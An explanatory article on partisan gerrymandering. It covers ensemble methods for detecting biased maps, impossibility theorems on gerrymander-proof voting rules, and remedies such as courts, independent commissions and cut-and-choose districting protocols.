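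Whether a party can win a district depends on more than its total vote. George W. Bush won 35.2 percent of the two-party vote in Massachusetts in 2000, and Donald Trump won 35.3 percent in 2016. Bush's voters could not have formed a majority in any district made of whole towns, while Trump's could have done so in two. The variance in the Republican share across towns was more than twice as high in 2016. In five of the 13 elections that Duchin's team studied, every possible map had an efficiency gap of at least 11 percent, so no map could have met the 8 percent threshold.

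Simulations in *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* (2021) suggest that Massachusetts Republicans might expect an average of 1.8 congressional seats. This need not contradict Duchin's result, because her team found that the Republican maximum varied from none to all nine seats, depending on the election. Because of this variation, any claim about what geography allows should specify which election's votes were used.

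People disagree about whether a bias of this kind is unfair. Ellenberg compares it to a referendum, in which people who feel strongly about an issue get no more votes than people who barely care. Some would apply the same reasoning to places and give each area one seat, however large its majority. Someone who thinks the side with more votes should govern will not find this convincing, since there are just as many losing voters whether a mapmaker packed them together or they chose to live near each other. An ensemble can be used to distinguish these two causes, but not to decide whether only one of them needs a remedy.

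### How much cancels out nationally

Kenny and colleagues used ensembles of 5,000 neutral maps per state to estimate the effect of the congressional maps drawn after the 2020 census. In 20 of the 44 states with more than one district, the actual map differed from the neutral ones by more than chance would readily explain. If every actual map had been a random draw from its state's ensemble, only about two would have differed that much.

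Compared with the neutral maps, the actual maps gave Republicans 8.6 extra seats in some states and Democrats 6.2 in others, for a net Republican gain of about 2.3 seats out of 435. About two of the extra Republican seats came from Texas, and slightly less than two of the extra Democratic seats came from Illinois. Democrats needed 51.1 percent of the national vote to win half the seats, but they would have needed 50.9 percent even under neutral maps. Most of their disadvantage therefore came from geography and the states' redistricting rules.

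The biases cancelled in the national seat count, but competition still fell. Only 34 districts had a baseline vote between 47.5 and 52.5 percent, compared with 50 under neutral maps. A party gained an average of 7.8 seats for each additional percentage point of the national vote, compared with 9.2 under neutral maps.

In *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, Jasny, Kenny and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison back to the maps drawn after 2010. They estimate that the Republican advantage from geography fell from about 14 seats to 10 over the decade, as Democratic gains in the suburbs slightly outweighed other changes. Deliberate mapmaking often worked against these shifts. For example, Texas's geography moved further towards Democrats than any other state's, but its new map had the largest increase in Republican bias.

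The estimated net effect of gerrymandering nationwide depends on the vote split that researchers assume. In their main analysis, Jasny and colleagues assumed a tied national vote and found a net effect of nearly zero after 2020. When they gave Democrats 51.5 percent of the vote, they found a Republican advantage consistent with Kenny and colleagues' estimate. Both studies cover maps drawn before the 2025 and 2026 redistricting, so they cannot show how far the newer changes cancelled each other out.

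### The choice of rules

An ensemble is neutral only with respect to the rules its designers include. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that if a state's redistricting rules favour one party, every neutral map will share that bias and the comparison will not detect it. A legislature could therefore hide an advantage by first passing a rule that helps it, such as a requirement to keep cities whole, and then drawing an ordinary map under that rule. Researchers can look for this by generating the ensemble again without the rule.

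Omitting a rule can cause the opposite error. Michigan requires its maps to be fair to the parties, but Kenny and colleagues left this requirement out because it was unclear which measure of fairness to use. They then found a Democratic bias in the map that Michigan's independent commission drew. The commission may have departed from the typical map partly because it was following the law.

Some rules also require legal judgment. Kenny and colleagues assumed that each state's actual map complied with the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters, and they matched that level of compliance in their neutral maps. They thought Texas had packed Democrats into some districts with large minority populations well beyond what the act might require. If an ensemble of neutral maps includes part of that packing, it will underestimate the bias.

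### The sample

Even with agreed rules, one program can produce some kinds of map more often than another does. Recombination tends to produce compact districts because a compact area usually has more spanning trees than a long, thin one. The original method gave every spanning tree an equal chance, but *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* notes that some newer versions use a faster procedure with different probabilities. A "typical" map is therefore typical of a particular program's output, and a result is more convincing if several methods produce it.

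A map-drawing program can also fail to explore the full range of possible maps. Ratliff and colleagues' search got stuck on the 160 districts of the Massachusetts state house. For state legislatures, they let district populations differ from the ideal by up to 12 percent, because many searches stalled at the usual legal limit of 10 percent. Kenny and colleagues used a different method, which starts with many blank maps and adds one district at a time to each. They also checked their results extensively. Such checks can reveal a bad sample, but they can't prove that a sample has missed nothing important.

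An ensemble also does not show the limits of what a mapmaker could do. In Ratliff and colleagues' data for Massachusetts, an ordinary run of 5,000 congressional maps included none with a Republican seat, but the short-burst search, which targeted such maps, found one. A result that is absent from a sample is probably rare, but it may still be possible.

### Outliers and intent

An outlier is evidence that something other than the included rules influenced the map, but the mapmaker may not have been trying to help a party. They might have wanted to protect particular incumbents, for example, or to weaken a minority group's influence. Kenny and colleagues did not study intent. Their outliers include court-drawn maps in Pennsylvania and North Carolina that favoured Democrats and a map in Iowa that favoured Republicans. They do not call these maps gerrymanders because they do not regard the people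 who drew them as partisan, although they leave open whether North Carolina's elected judges were partisan.

The largest biases tend to occur where one party controls how the boundaries are drawn, and they usually favour that party. This pattern across states is stronger evidence of deliberate bias than any one outlier. In an individual case, a court would still need evidence such as emails or draft maps to establish what the mapmakers wanted.

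A deliberate gerrymander can also look normal. A party with the same software could draw its own ensemble and choose the most favourable map that would not stand out. In the nine-voter example, B wins under 60 of the 280 partitions, or 21 percent. Someone could deliberately choose one of those 60 to reverse the majority's decision, and no outlier test would flag the map.

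## Can an aggregation rule be immune to how people are grouped?

A rule is *gerrymander-proof* if its final result is the same under every permitted partition. With such a rule, nobody would need to detect biased maps. A referendum meets this standard, but it is harder to find a gerrymander-proof rule in which each unit reaches its own result first.

Bervoets and Merlin looked for such rules in their two-tier model, where the final rule g can be any function of the list of unit winners alone. Units may use any voting rule, and different units may use different ones, as long as a unit's winner depends only on the people in it and their votes. Any partition that leaves no unit empty is allowed.

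### Moving one voter

Bervoets and Merlin state that immunity to every possible regrouping is equivalent to immunity to a single voter's move, although the first sounds like a much stronger requirement. They leave the proof to the reader.

If no regrouping can change the result, then moving one voter can't either, because that is a kind of regrouping. Conversely, if no single move can change the result, then no regrouping can, because a mapmaker can turn any partition into any other by moving one voter at a time, without ever emptying a unit. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each have a unit alone, Cal and Dee share a third, and the mapmaker wants Ann and Ben to trade places. Cal joins Ann, Ann joins Ben, Ben joins Cal, and Cal goes back to Dee.

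So if redrawing the map can change the winner, there is some partition in which moving just one person changes the winner. That partition may be very different from the current map, so one student registering in another state wouldn't necessarily be able to swing the next election.

### One dissenter against everyone else

Bervoets and Merlin then add a condition called local unanimity, under which a candidate who gets every vote in a unit wins that unit. They prove that a gerrymander-proof rule with this property is either constant, so that the same candidate wins whatever the votes are, or has a candidate z such that, when everyone else votes for z, any single voter can change the winner by voting for somebody else. The new winner need not be the candidate that voter chose.

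A lemma shows that if one voter has this power, every voter does. Suppose Ann can change the result by voting for b when everyone else votes for a. The partition doesn't affect the result, so we can put Ann alone in the first unit. By local unanimity, that unit elects b and the others elect a, so g returns a different result for the list b, a, …, a than for a, a, …, a.

Now suppose Ann votes for a and only Ben votes for b. With Ben alone in the first unit, g again receives b, a, …, a and must return the same result as before. So Ben also overturns unanimity. Because the rule is gerrymander-proof, he can do so from any unit, and the same argument works for every other voter.

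If no voter has this power, the rule must be constant. Suppose nine voters are divided into three units, and seven vote for candidate a and two for candidate b. If the two b voters form one unit, the unit winners are b, a, a. If each b voter is alone in a unit, the winners are b, b, a. The votes are the same in both cases, so g must return the same overall winner. The number of units a candidate wins therefore cannot matter, as long as each candidate wins at least one.

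Let z be the overall winner when all nine people vote for a. If one person switches to b, z still wins, because no single person can overturn unanimity. So z wins when the list is b, a, a, and therefore also when it is b, b, a. The second list can come from eight votes for b and one for a. If the last a voter also switches to b, the winner again stays the same, so z wins even when everyone votes for b.

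Majority rule fails because it depends on how many units each side wins.

### The rules that survive

For two candidates, Bervoets and Merlin list every gerrymander-proof rule that satisfies local unanimity. Apart from constant rules, there are only four, which they call unanimity rules. They then weaken local unanimity so that it applies only to single-voter units, where the voter must get the candidate they voted for. This adds eight parity rules, which depend on whether a number of votes is odd or even.

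| Rule | When a wins | Winner if a has five votes out of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Always, or never | a, or b |
| Unanimity | Only if everyone votes for a | b |
| Unanimity | Unless everyone votes for b | a |
| Unanimity | Only if everyone votes for b | b |
| Unanimity | Unless everyone votes for a | a |
| Parity (eight rules) | If a's total is odd, or if it is even | a, or b |

The first two unanimity rules are familiar. Suppose a jury can convict only if all twelve members agree. If the jurors split into three tables of four, and each table reported "guilty" only if all four members voted to convict, the seating would not affect the verdict. The other two rules are perverse, because under one a candidate wins only by getting no votes, and under the other a candidate loses only by getting all of them.

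In the simplest parity rule, A wins a unit if it gets an odd number of votes there, and wins overall if it wins an odd number of units. The grouping has no effect because A's total is odd exactly when an odd number of units have odd counts. In the nine-voter example, A has five votes and would win under all 280 partitions. With a sixth vote, it would lose under all of them. Bervoets and Merlin include such a rule to show that anyone who insists on full immunity is left with "very few ugly options", not to recommend it.

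### Units of fixed size

The lemma puts one voter alone in a unit and gives that unit the same weight as one with thousands of people, which Bervoets and Merlin acknowledge as a limit of their model. Such unequal units have existed (they mention Old Sarum, an English borough that had seven voters in the nineteenth century), but modern electoral law usually forbids them.

A mapmaker has much more power when units can be any size. In one example, 48 people vote in three units of 16. Candidate c gets 30 votes, a gets 12 and b gets 6, and each unit goes to the candidate with the most votes there. If sizes can vary, the mapmaker can put all 30 of c's supporters in one unit and split a's and b's supporters equally between the other two. Candidate a then wins both of those units by six votes to three, and so defeats c. If every unit must have 16 voters, no partition can defeat c.

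Bervoets and Merlin's *On Avoiding Vote Swapping* therefore keeps the size of each unit fixed and studies vote exchanges like those that Ralph Nader's supporters proposed. One British website claimed to have arranged 21,410 such swaps between Green and Labour supporters in 2015. Suppose three units have ten voters each. Candidate c wins all three with six, four and four votes, while a gets four, three and three, and b gets none, three and three. If a's four supporters in the first unit trade votes with two b supporters in each of the other units, a wins those two units by five votes to four, although each candidate's total stays the same.

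If each unit's rule ignores who cast which vote, the overall rule is immune to vote swapping exactly when it is immune to regrouping that keeps unit sizes fixed.

Bervoets and Merlin prove that no two-tier rule of this kind can be immune to swapping and also meet two modest conditions. The first requires a candidate to get at least one vote to win a unit and at least one unit to win overall. The second requires that no single voter can overturn the unanimous choice of all the others.

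They illustrate the proof with two candidates, a and b, and two units of three voters that use the same rule. A candidate who wins both units wins overall. If the units vote aaa and bbb, each candidate wins one. Swapping all three pairs of votes between the units turns them into bbb and aaa, so the overall winner must be the same whichever unit each candidate wins. Suppose that winner is a; the argument for b is the same with the names reversed. Then b must win both units to win overall.

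Who should win a unit with the votes baa? Suppose it is b.

- With the units baa and bbb, b wins both units and the election. One swap turns them into bba and bba, so b must still win, and bba must also elect b.
- With the units baa and bba, b therefore wins both units again. But one swap turns these into aaa and bbb, where a wins overall.

This is a contradiction, so baa must elect a. With the units baa and bbb, a then wins one unit and hence the election. The swap that produces bba and bba must leave a as the winner, so bba must also elect a. Since one vote wins a unit for a and one unit wins the election, a can win with one vote out of six, and any voter can overturn an otherwise unanimous choice of b.

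Tiny units are therefore not the cause of the problem. The result still covers every partition with the given sizes, including those that put people from opposite ends of a country in one district. If the law permits fewer partitions, a rule has fewer cases to satisfy, and with only one permitted partition every rule is immune. Restricting who draws the units and how may therefore still help. The theorems also don't measure how often a rule goes wrong. Majority rule isn't immune, even though it elects the pooled majority's choice under most partitions of the nine voters.

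### Counting each result once per member

Another possible remedy is to give larger units more weight. Chambers (2008), in *Consistent representative democracy*, studies a condition called *representative consistency*. Under this condition, applying a voting rule within each block of voters, and then applying it again as if every member had voted for their block's result, must produce the same outcome as applying the rule once to everyone's original votes.

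Written as a formula, with blocks of n₁, …, n_m people whose results are r₁, …, r_m, the condition is

f(all votes) = f(r₁ repeated n₁ times, …, r_m repeated n_m times).

This condition is stricter than gerrymander-proofness in one respect, because it also requires the two-tier result to match a direct vote. Majority rule still fails it. In the partition AAA, ABB, ABB, each block gives all three of its votes to its winner, so B wins six to three, although A would win a direct vote five to four.

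Chambers proves that, with finitely many options, every rule satisfying representative consistency, anonymity (it doesn't matter who casts which vote) and unanimity (an option that gets every vote wins) is what he calls a *partial priority rule*. Such a rule uses a fixed partial order of the options, in which any two options have a greatest option at or below both. The outcome is the greatest option at or below all those that received votes. Suppose a board can adopt plan x, adopt plan y or keep the current policy, which is below both plans in the order, and neither plan is above the other. If everyone votes for x, the board adopts x. If some vote for x and others for y, it keeps the current policy, even if nobody voted for it.

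Grouping has no effect under these rules because the result depends only on which votes appear, not on their order or how many times each appears. But this also means that 999 votes for x and one for y give the same result as one for x and 999 for y. Chambers interprets the rules as giving each voter a veto over certain options. With only two options, they are the two unanimity rules from Bervoets and Merlin's list.

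### An outcome for every proportion

The number of votes can matter if the rule has infinitely many possible outcomes. In *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, a 2005 working paper published in 2009, Chambers proves that under his three conditions, when votes are divided between any two options, either every mixture gives the same outcome or every proportion gives a different one. A rule that gives the same outcome at 51 percent and 60 percent must therefore also give the same outcome at 1 percent and 99 percent.

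Majority rule fails this test because it discards margins. The blocks AAB and AAA each count as three votes for A in the second tier, but if two more people vote for B, the majority of all five individual votes is B in the first case and A in the second.

To find rules that avoid this, Chambers represents each vote as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means B and 1 means A. A district's result can then be a number such as 0.57, which might mean that 57 percent of its representatives support A. The simplest rule takes the average, which is 5/9 in the nine-voter example under every partition.

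Other averages work too. A *quasi-proportional rule* transforms each vote with a continuous, strictly increasing function h, averages the transformed values and then reverses the transformation:

f(x₁, …, x_n) = h⁻¹( (h(x₁) + … + h(x_n)) / n ).

Chambers uses a classical theorem about averages to show that these are the only rules on this scale that satisfy his three conditions and whose outcome changes continuously with the votes and rises whenever anyone's vote rises.

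Quasi-proportional rules can come close to majority rule. One of Chambers's functions rises steeply from 0 to 0.49 as x goes from 0 to 0.01, climbs slowly to 0.5 at x = 0.99, and then rises steeply to 1. With this function, a unit with the votes AAA returns 1 and a unit with ABB returns about 0.007. Combining AAA, ABB and ABB gives about 0.991, as does every other partition of the same nine votes. If this result is the probability that A wins a lottery, A is almost certain to win under any map.

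But the small decimals contain the information that winner-take-all districts discard. If officials round the units' results to 0 or 1 before combining them, AAA, ABB and ABB become 1, 0 and 0, and B wins again. Chambers also sees a practical problem, because a district in which everyone has a firm preference would have to send a representative who votes by lottery, and he thinks a suitably disinterested politician may be hard to find.

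His approximation applies only to a choice between two basic options. For three or more, Chambers adds the natural condition that an option's share of the outcome must not fall if everyone gives it at least as much weight as before. The only rule left is then the ordinary average, which makes the outcome proportional to the votes.

### Rankings instead of winners

Voters could also rank the options, and each unit could pass up a ranking. This contains more information than the name of a winner, but Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, proves that it is not enough. With four or more options, no rule for combining rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

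- representative consistency, with each block's ranking counted once per member;
- weak Pareto, which requires the overall ranking to put x above y if everybody prefers x to y;
- anonymity, which requires the rule to treat all people alike;
- neutrality, which requires the rule to treat all options alike.

People may rank options as tied, and the rule must work for groups of any finite size. Having infinitely many options doesn't help here, although it did in Chambers's setting.

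One part of the proof needs only three people.

| Person | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | w, x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z, w, x |
| 3 | x, w, z, y |

Persons 2 and 3 have opposite rankings. Neutrality allows only three results for a pair of opposites, one of which is a tie among all four options. Suppose persons 2 and 3 produce that tie. Mori applies Chambers's 2008 theorem, with whole rankings in place of options, to show that repeating a ranking makes no difference. Person 1 and their own opposite would also produce a complete tie, and a second copy of person 1's ranking would not break it. Adding person 1 to persons 2 and 3 therefore leaves all four options tied.

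Suppose instead that persons 1 and 2 are grouped first. Exchanging w with y and x with z turns one of their rankings into the other, so by neutrality the group ties w with y and x with z. Both people prefer w to x, so the group ranks w and y above x and z. The group and person 3 both rank w above z, so by weak Pareto the final ranking must too, whereas the other grouping produced a complete tie. Mori rules out the remaining two results for opposite rankings in a similar way.

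With three options or fewer, exactly two rules meet the conditions (they coincide when there are only two options). One puts every option that anybody ranks first into a tie at the top, then repeats the process with the remaining options. The other does the same from the bottom up, starting with every option that anybody ranks last. If x and y are the only options, both rules produce a tie even when 999 people prefer x and one person prefers y.

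The top-down rule fails with four options because a group's ranking can omit one member's preference between two of them. Suppose the first person ranks the options w, x, z, y, the second ranks them w, y, x, z, and the third ranks them x, w, y, z. Applied to all three people at once, the rule ties w and x for first place and ties y and z below them, because the first person prefers z to y. If the first two people form a group, it ranks w first, x and y tied second, and z last. Combining that ranking with the third person's puts y above z instead of tying them.

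Mori also considers people who can rank gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. If someone would take an even chance of x or z over y for certain, their preference for x over y must be stronger than their preference for y over z. Economists describe such *expected-utility preferences* with numbers, but the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the numbers can't be used to tell whether one person cares more than another. The extra detail makes the result worse, because the same four conditions now conflict even when there are only three options.

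In this setting, Mori also considers a stronger Pareto condition, which requires the overall result to favour x over y if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. With three or more options, no rule can meet both this condition and representative consistency, even if it treats people or options unequally.

### The Borda count

All four of Mori's original conditions are necessary for the impossibility. A rule that always declares a complete tie fails only weak Pareto, and a rule that follows the highest person on a fixed list fails only anonymity. The *Borda count*, which gives options points based on each person's ranking, fails only representative consistency. In Mori's version, an option gets one point from each person for every option, including itself, that the person ranks no higher than it.

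His counterexample has one person who favours x, one who favours y and one who is indifferent.

| | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person who favours x | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Indifferent person | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Person who favours y | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pooled total | 8 | 8 | 7 |

When all three people's points are pooled, x and y tie for first place. If the person who favours x is grouped with the indifferent person, their combined points are 6, 5 and 5, so the group ranks x first and the other two equal second. The group has two members, so its ranking counts twice and contributes 6, 4 and 4 points. Adding the third person's 2, 3 and 2 gives 8, 7 and 6, so x wins.

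One person favours x, one favours y, and a third is indifferent. If the indifferent person is grouped with the one who favours x, then x wins. These two people give x a lead of only one point over y, but counting the group's ranking twice, once per member, doubles that lead. If the indifferent person is grouped with the one who favours y, then y wins. Grouping the two people who disagree leaves x and y tied. Whoever forms the groups can therefore choose the winner, even though each group has the correct weight.

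### Passing totals upward

The problem disappears if the group passes up its points instead of its ranking. It reports 6, 5 and 5, the third person adds 2, 3 and 2, and the totals are 8, 8 and 7 again. In general, if person i gives option x a score of u_i(x), the totals from the units always add up to the same number:

Σ over units j of (Σ over people i in unit j of u_i(x)) = Σ over all people i of u_i(x).

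Units can also report averages, as long as they include their head counts. The averages for the group of two are 3, 2.5 and 2.5. Multiplying each by two and adding the third person's points recovers the pooled totals. Without the head counts, an official might weight the two units' averages equally, and y would then win by 2.75 points to 2.5. So x wins if the group of two reports a ranking, y wins if it reports averages without a head count, and x and y correctly tie if it reports totals.

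This does not contradict the impossibility theorems. Bervoets and Merlin let each unit report only its winner to the next tier, and Mori considers only preferences whose strength can't be compared between people. He notes that when utilities are comparable, a condition much like representative consistency is compatible with several utilitarian rules, which rank outcomes by people's combined welfare.

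### What the totals require

Everyone's scores must be on one scale, fixed before groups form. Another of Mori's examples shows what happens if a group rescales its result. Under relative utilitarianism, each person's favourite option scores 1 and their least favourite 0, unless they are indifferent between all the options. Suppose one person gives x, z and y scores of 1, ½ and 0, a second gives them 0, ½ and 1, and a third, who is indifferent, gives every option 0. Each option totals 1, so they tie. Now suppose the first and third people form a group, whose average scores are ½, ¼ and 0. If these averages are counted twice, once for each member, and added to the second person's scores, the options still tie. But if the group first stretches its averages back to 1, ½ and 0, x wins with a total of 2.

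A common scale can be set by convention, such as one vote per person or a fixed set of points for each ranking, without anyone having to measure feelings. Adding up the scores then gives the same totals under every grouping, whatever the numbers mean. That doesn't show that the option with the highest total is best for people as a whole. If one person uses 10 for a mild preference and another saves it for a desperate need, adding their scores treats the two as equal however people are grouped.

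Units also have to report enough detail for the final calculation. For a sum of scores, each unit can report one total per option, plus its head count if the final result is an average. For a rule that compares options in pairs, it must report the votes for each pair. For a median, it must report how many people gave each score, because the median of the units' medians is generally not the median of everyone. Ordinary two-tier majority voting has this problem, since the majority choice between two options is a median. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the units AAA, ABB and ABB have medians of 1, 0 and 0. The median of those three is 0, but the median of all nine votes is 1. The same requirements apply to districts and to clusters of people whose ratings developers use to train an AI system.

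Proportional representation is fully immune to grouping only in theory, because parties can only win whole seats. In a five-seat district, a party's share of the seats can change only in steps of 20 percent, so the seat totals can still depend on which voters share a district. More seats per district make the steps smaller. Grouping also matters if officials weight each unit's average by its number of residents instead of the number who voted. Each voter in a low-turnout unit then counts for more than voters elsewhere, and moving those voters to another unit changes the result.

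Adding totals also means that a unit's own winner no longer affects the final decision. This is a loss if people want a local representative with a say in that decision, but units can still elect someone for local purposes.

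## Who should draw the boundaries, and does the procedure help?

As long as each district elects its own winner, somebody has to draw the districts, and no acceptable way of counting the winners makes the choice of boundaries harmless. Courts can restrain the mapmaker by striking maps down, a commission can take over the drawing, or the two parties can share it. Larger districts with several seats can also make the boundaries matter less. But someone has to adopt these measures, and often the same people can suspend them.

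### Courts

After *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), a plaintiff cannot use an efficiency gap or an ensemble to win a partisan gerrymandering case in federal court, however lopsided the map. State courts can still strike down maps that violate state law. Pennsylvania's supreme court did so in 2018 with the help of an ensemble, as Tucker-Foltz (2019) recounts in *A Cut-And-Choose Mechanism to Prevent Gerrymandering*.

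Federal judges could also still hear claims about race. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits practices that give members of a racial group less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives they want. Courts had read it to require some districts where a minority group is the majority. This requirement also limited partisan mapmakers, because race and party preference are often correlated in the states where most of these cases arise.

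The US Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided by six votes to three on 29 April 2026. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's 2022 map probably violated Section 2 because it lacked a second district with a black majority. The state drew a new map with one, and opponents sued. The Court held that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander because Section 2 had not required the extra district.

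Challengers must now present evidence for a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. They usually offer an alternative map to show that another minority district is possible. They may no longer use race to draw it, and it must meet all the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones. Suppose a legislature wants its party to win five of six seats. An alternative map with another majority-black district would fail if it reduced the party's seats to four. Challengers must also show racial bloc voting that party preference does not explain.

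Together with *Rucho*, this gives a legislature a strong defence against a racial claim. It can say that it was targeting Democrats, and federal courts cannot hear complaints about partisan targeting. The majority thought computers would let challengers find a racially fairer map that still met the state's aims, if one existed. But where race and party are closely linked, there may be no such map. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan called the new burden of proof "well-nigh impossible", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that Section 2 now merely repeats the Constitution's ban on deliberate vote dilution.

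In response, Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, suspended the House primaries, for which early voting was due to start that Saturday, and urged legislators to pass a new map. The Republicans' target there in 2026 was the 6th district, which the state had drawn with a black majority.

### Independent commissions

In the 2020 round of redistricting, commissions drew the first plan in 15 of the 44 states with more than one congressional district, and legislatures drew it in the other 29. Some states let politicians veto a commission's plan, and a deadlock could send the job to a court, a backup commission or party leaders.

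McCartan, Kenny and colleagues (2024), in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, compare these arrangements by modeling each as a game between the parties. One player proposes a map, others may veto or challenge it, and another body decides if they cannot agree. Solving the game gives a single number for how far a party can tilt the final map. They then compare changes between the 2010 and 2020 maps in states that adopted reforms and states that did not, using neutral computer-drawn maps to account for geography.

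They estimate that replacing a one-party legislature with an independent commission removes about half an excess seat per state. That is substantial, since a congressional gerrymander usually gains less than one or two seats in a state. The share of competitive seats rises from 25 to 38 percent. These figures depend on the assumption that maps in both groups of states would otherwise have changed similarly.

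A commission's effect depends on its design. Michigan's plan faces no partisan veto, and courts can review it. New York also starts with a commission, but politicians can block its plan. Ohio requires supermajorities and uses a bipartisan commission as a backup. Of these three designs, only Michigan's would make seats more responsive to votes if every state adopted it. McCartan and colleagues estimate that it would also give Democrats 22 more House seats on average, which is hard to reconcile with Kenny and colleagues' estimate of a net Republican gain of only about 2.3 seats. The half-seat effect is better supported because it is based on reforms that states actually made.

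Commissions can also fail to agree on a map, or legislators can bypass them. New York's commission could not agree, so the legislature drew its own map. The state's highest court struck that map down in 2022 and had a special master draw another. In December 2023 a court set the replacement aside and sent the job back to the commission, according to Mississippi Free Press' *How Politicians Can Draw Fairer Election Districts*. Virginia's commission, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, also deadlocked. Utah voters created a commission in 2018, but two years later Republican legislators changed the law so that they could bypass its maps. Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca (2023) describe the Virginia and Utah cases in *A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*. They also doubt that commissions will spread to states where citizens cannot put a proposal on the ballot.

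California voters used ballot propositions to give a commission the power to draw congressional districts. The commission did its job, but in November 2025 voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced its map with the Democratic legislature's. The measure was a response to the new Republican map in Texas. WTOP (2025) reported that Democrats could win as many as 48 of California's 52 seats under the state's new map.

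A state's commission binds only that state, but control of the House depends on results in every state. Californians could not vote for neutral maps in Texas, so even a voter who preferred neutral maps everywhere had a reason to abandon California's. Democratic legislators in Virginia and New York pursued constitutional amendments to allow early redistricting in their states too. In Missouri, opponents of a new Republican map tried to block it with a petition that could suspend it until a statewide vote.

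### Cut and choose

Commissions and courts both need neutral people whom the two parties trust. Several researchers have tried to avoid the need for neutral people by adapting the method of sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses.

In Tucker-Foltz's version, one party divides the state into equal districts. The other party sees the map and then picks a threshold of at least half of a district's votes. A party wins a district if its vote there exceeds the threshold. If neither party exceeds it, a coin toss decides the district.

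Suppose that in Tapp's 50-voter state, blue proposes the plan that gives it 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 votes in the five ten-voter districts, and red chooses the threshold.

| Red's threshold | Certain blue seats | Certain red seats | Coin tosses | Red's average seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to just under 60% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 60% to just under 90% | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 90% to just under 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

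Red will choose a threshold of 60 percent. This turns blue's three narrow wins into coin tosses but doesn't affect red's two landslides, so blue wins 1.5 seats on average. Blue would do better to draw two entirely blue districts and three entirely red ones, which guarantees it two seats at any threshold.

The method works because the chooser's average result over all thresholds is always proportional to its vote. Here the average is

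(0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 2.5) / 0.5 = 3 seats,

or 60 percent of five. A different map would change the rows of the table but not this average. Red can therefore always find a threshold that gives it at least three seats on average, and the best blue can do is to make every threshold equally good. Tucker-Foltz proves that with optimal play both parties get a proportional number of seats on average, apart from rounding to the nearest half-seat in the chooser's favour. There is also always an optimal outcome in which the threshold is the usual 50 percent.

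The proof assumes that the parties know every vote in advance, care only about their average number of seats and can group voters in any way. If the party that draws the map miscalculates, the result could be hard to defend in public. In Wisconsin's 2012 congressional election, for example, Democrats won three of eight seats with 50.4 percent of the vote. A threshold of 63 percent would have raised their average number of seats to five, but four of the eight seats would have been decided at random.

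### I cut, you freeze

*A Partisan Districting Protocol with Provably Nonpartisan Outcomes* (Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, 2017) proposes a method without coin tosses. One party draws a complete map. The other party makes one district final, redraws the rest and hands the map back. The parties take turns doing this until every district is final.

A party may freeze only a district that its opponent drew, which Ellenberg calls crucial. If parties could freeze their own districts, the first to move could immediately pack any group it chose into one.

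In a state with many districts, optimal play gives a party with a share α of the vote

2α² of the seats if α is at most ½, and 1 − 2(1 − α)² if it is more.

A party with 60 percent of the vote therefore gets 68 percent of the seats, and its opponent gets 32 percent. If either party drew the map alone, the larger could take every seat and the smaller up to 80 percent. Under the procedure, with any odd number of districts, the party with more than half the vote wins most of the seats, whichever party starts.

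These results assume that the parties can divide the population as finely as they like. In the nine-voter example, with three units of three voters, five votes for A and four for B, the majority can lose if A draws first, because B has a winning reply to every map. If B draws first, A wins two units whatever B does.

| A's first map | B freezes | B redraws the rest as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA, ABB, ABB | ABB | AAA, ABB |
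| AAA, AAB, BBB | AAA | ABB, ABB |
| AAB, AAB, ABB | ABB | AAA, ABB |

Each reply produces AAA, ABB and ABB, the only pattern that elects B. A loses because the units are too small for it to lead in all three. If 25 A voters and 20 B voters form three units of 15, A can start by drawing units in which it has 9, 8 and 8 votes. B then has to freeze a unit that A wins, which leaves B too few votes to win both of the others. A also wins two units if B starts.

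Tucker-Foltz objects that the protocol gives an extra advantage to the party that draws the first map. Under Pegden and colleagues' exact formula, which party has the advantage depends on the number of districts. To win one seat out of four, a party needs about 19 percent of the vote if it draws first and 33 percent if it draws second. For one seat out of five, the figures are about 27 percent if it draws first and 19 percent if second. In both cases, the party that divides the last two districts has the advantage.

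Pegden and colleagues also prove a limit on packing. For any group with as many people as one district, either party can ensure that no district contains more than 2/√n of the group, where n is the number of districts. This limit is a third of the group when there are 36 districts, but it has no effect when there are four or fewer. The proof still works when districts must be connected, but the result protects the group only if one of the parties wants to protect it.

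The seat formula has no such geographic version, because an evenly spread majority would win every district however the parties play. The model also counts a district with 50.1 percent support as a win, although a party would want a safer margin. Pegden and colleagues expect the general balance between the parties to hold in practice, but not the exact numbers.

### Define and combine

In Palmer and colleagues' Define–Combine Procedure, one party divides a state that needs N districts into 2N connected subdistricts of equal population. The other party then joins neighbouring subdistricts in pairs to make the final map.

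They illustrate it with a simplified Iowa of 30 equal precincts, five districts and a tied statewide vote. Either party could win four seats to one if it drew the map alone. Under the procedure, the party that defines the subdistricts wins three to two. Going first is still an advantage, but it shifts only one seat, compared with three when one party draws the whole map.

Packing becomes risky under these rules, as Palmer explains in BU Today's *Can Algorithms Lick Politicians’ Gerrymandering?*. If Republicans draw a subdistrict that is 80 percent Democratic, Democrats can pair it with one that is 30 percent Democratic and win the combined district with 55 percent. Democrats cannot gain much more than that, because they can only combine the subdistricts Republicans drew.

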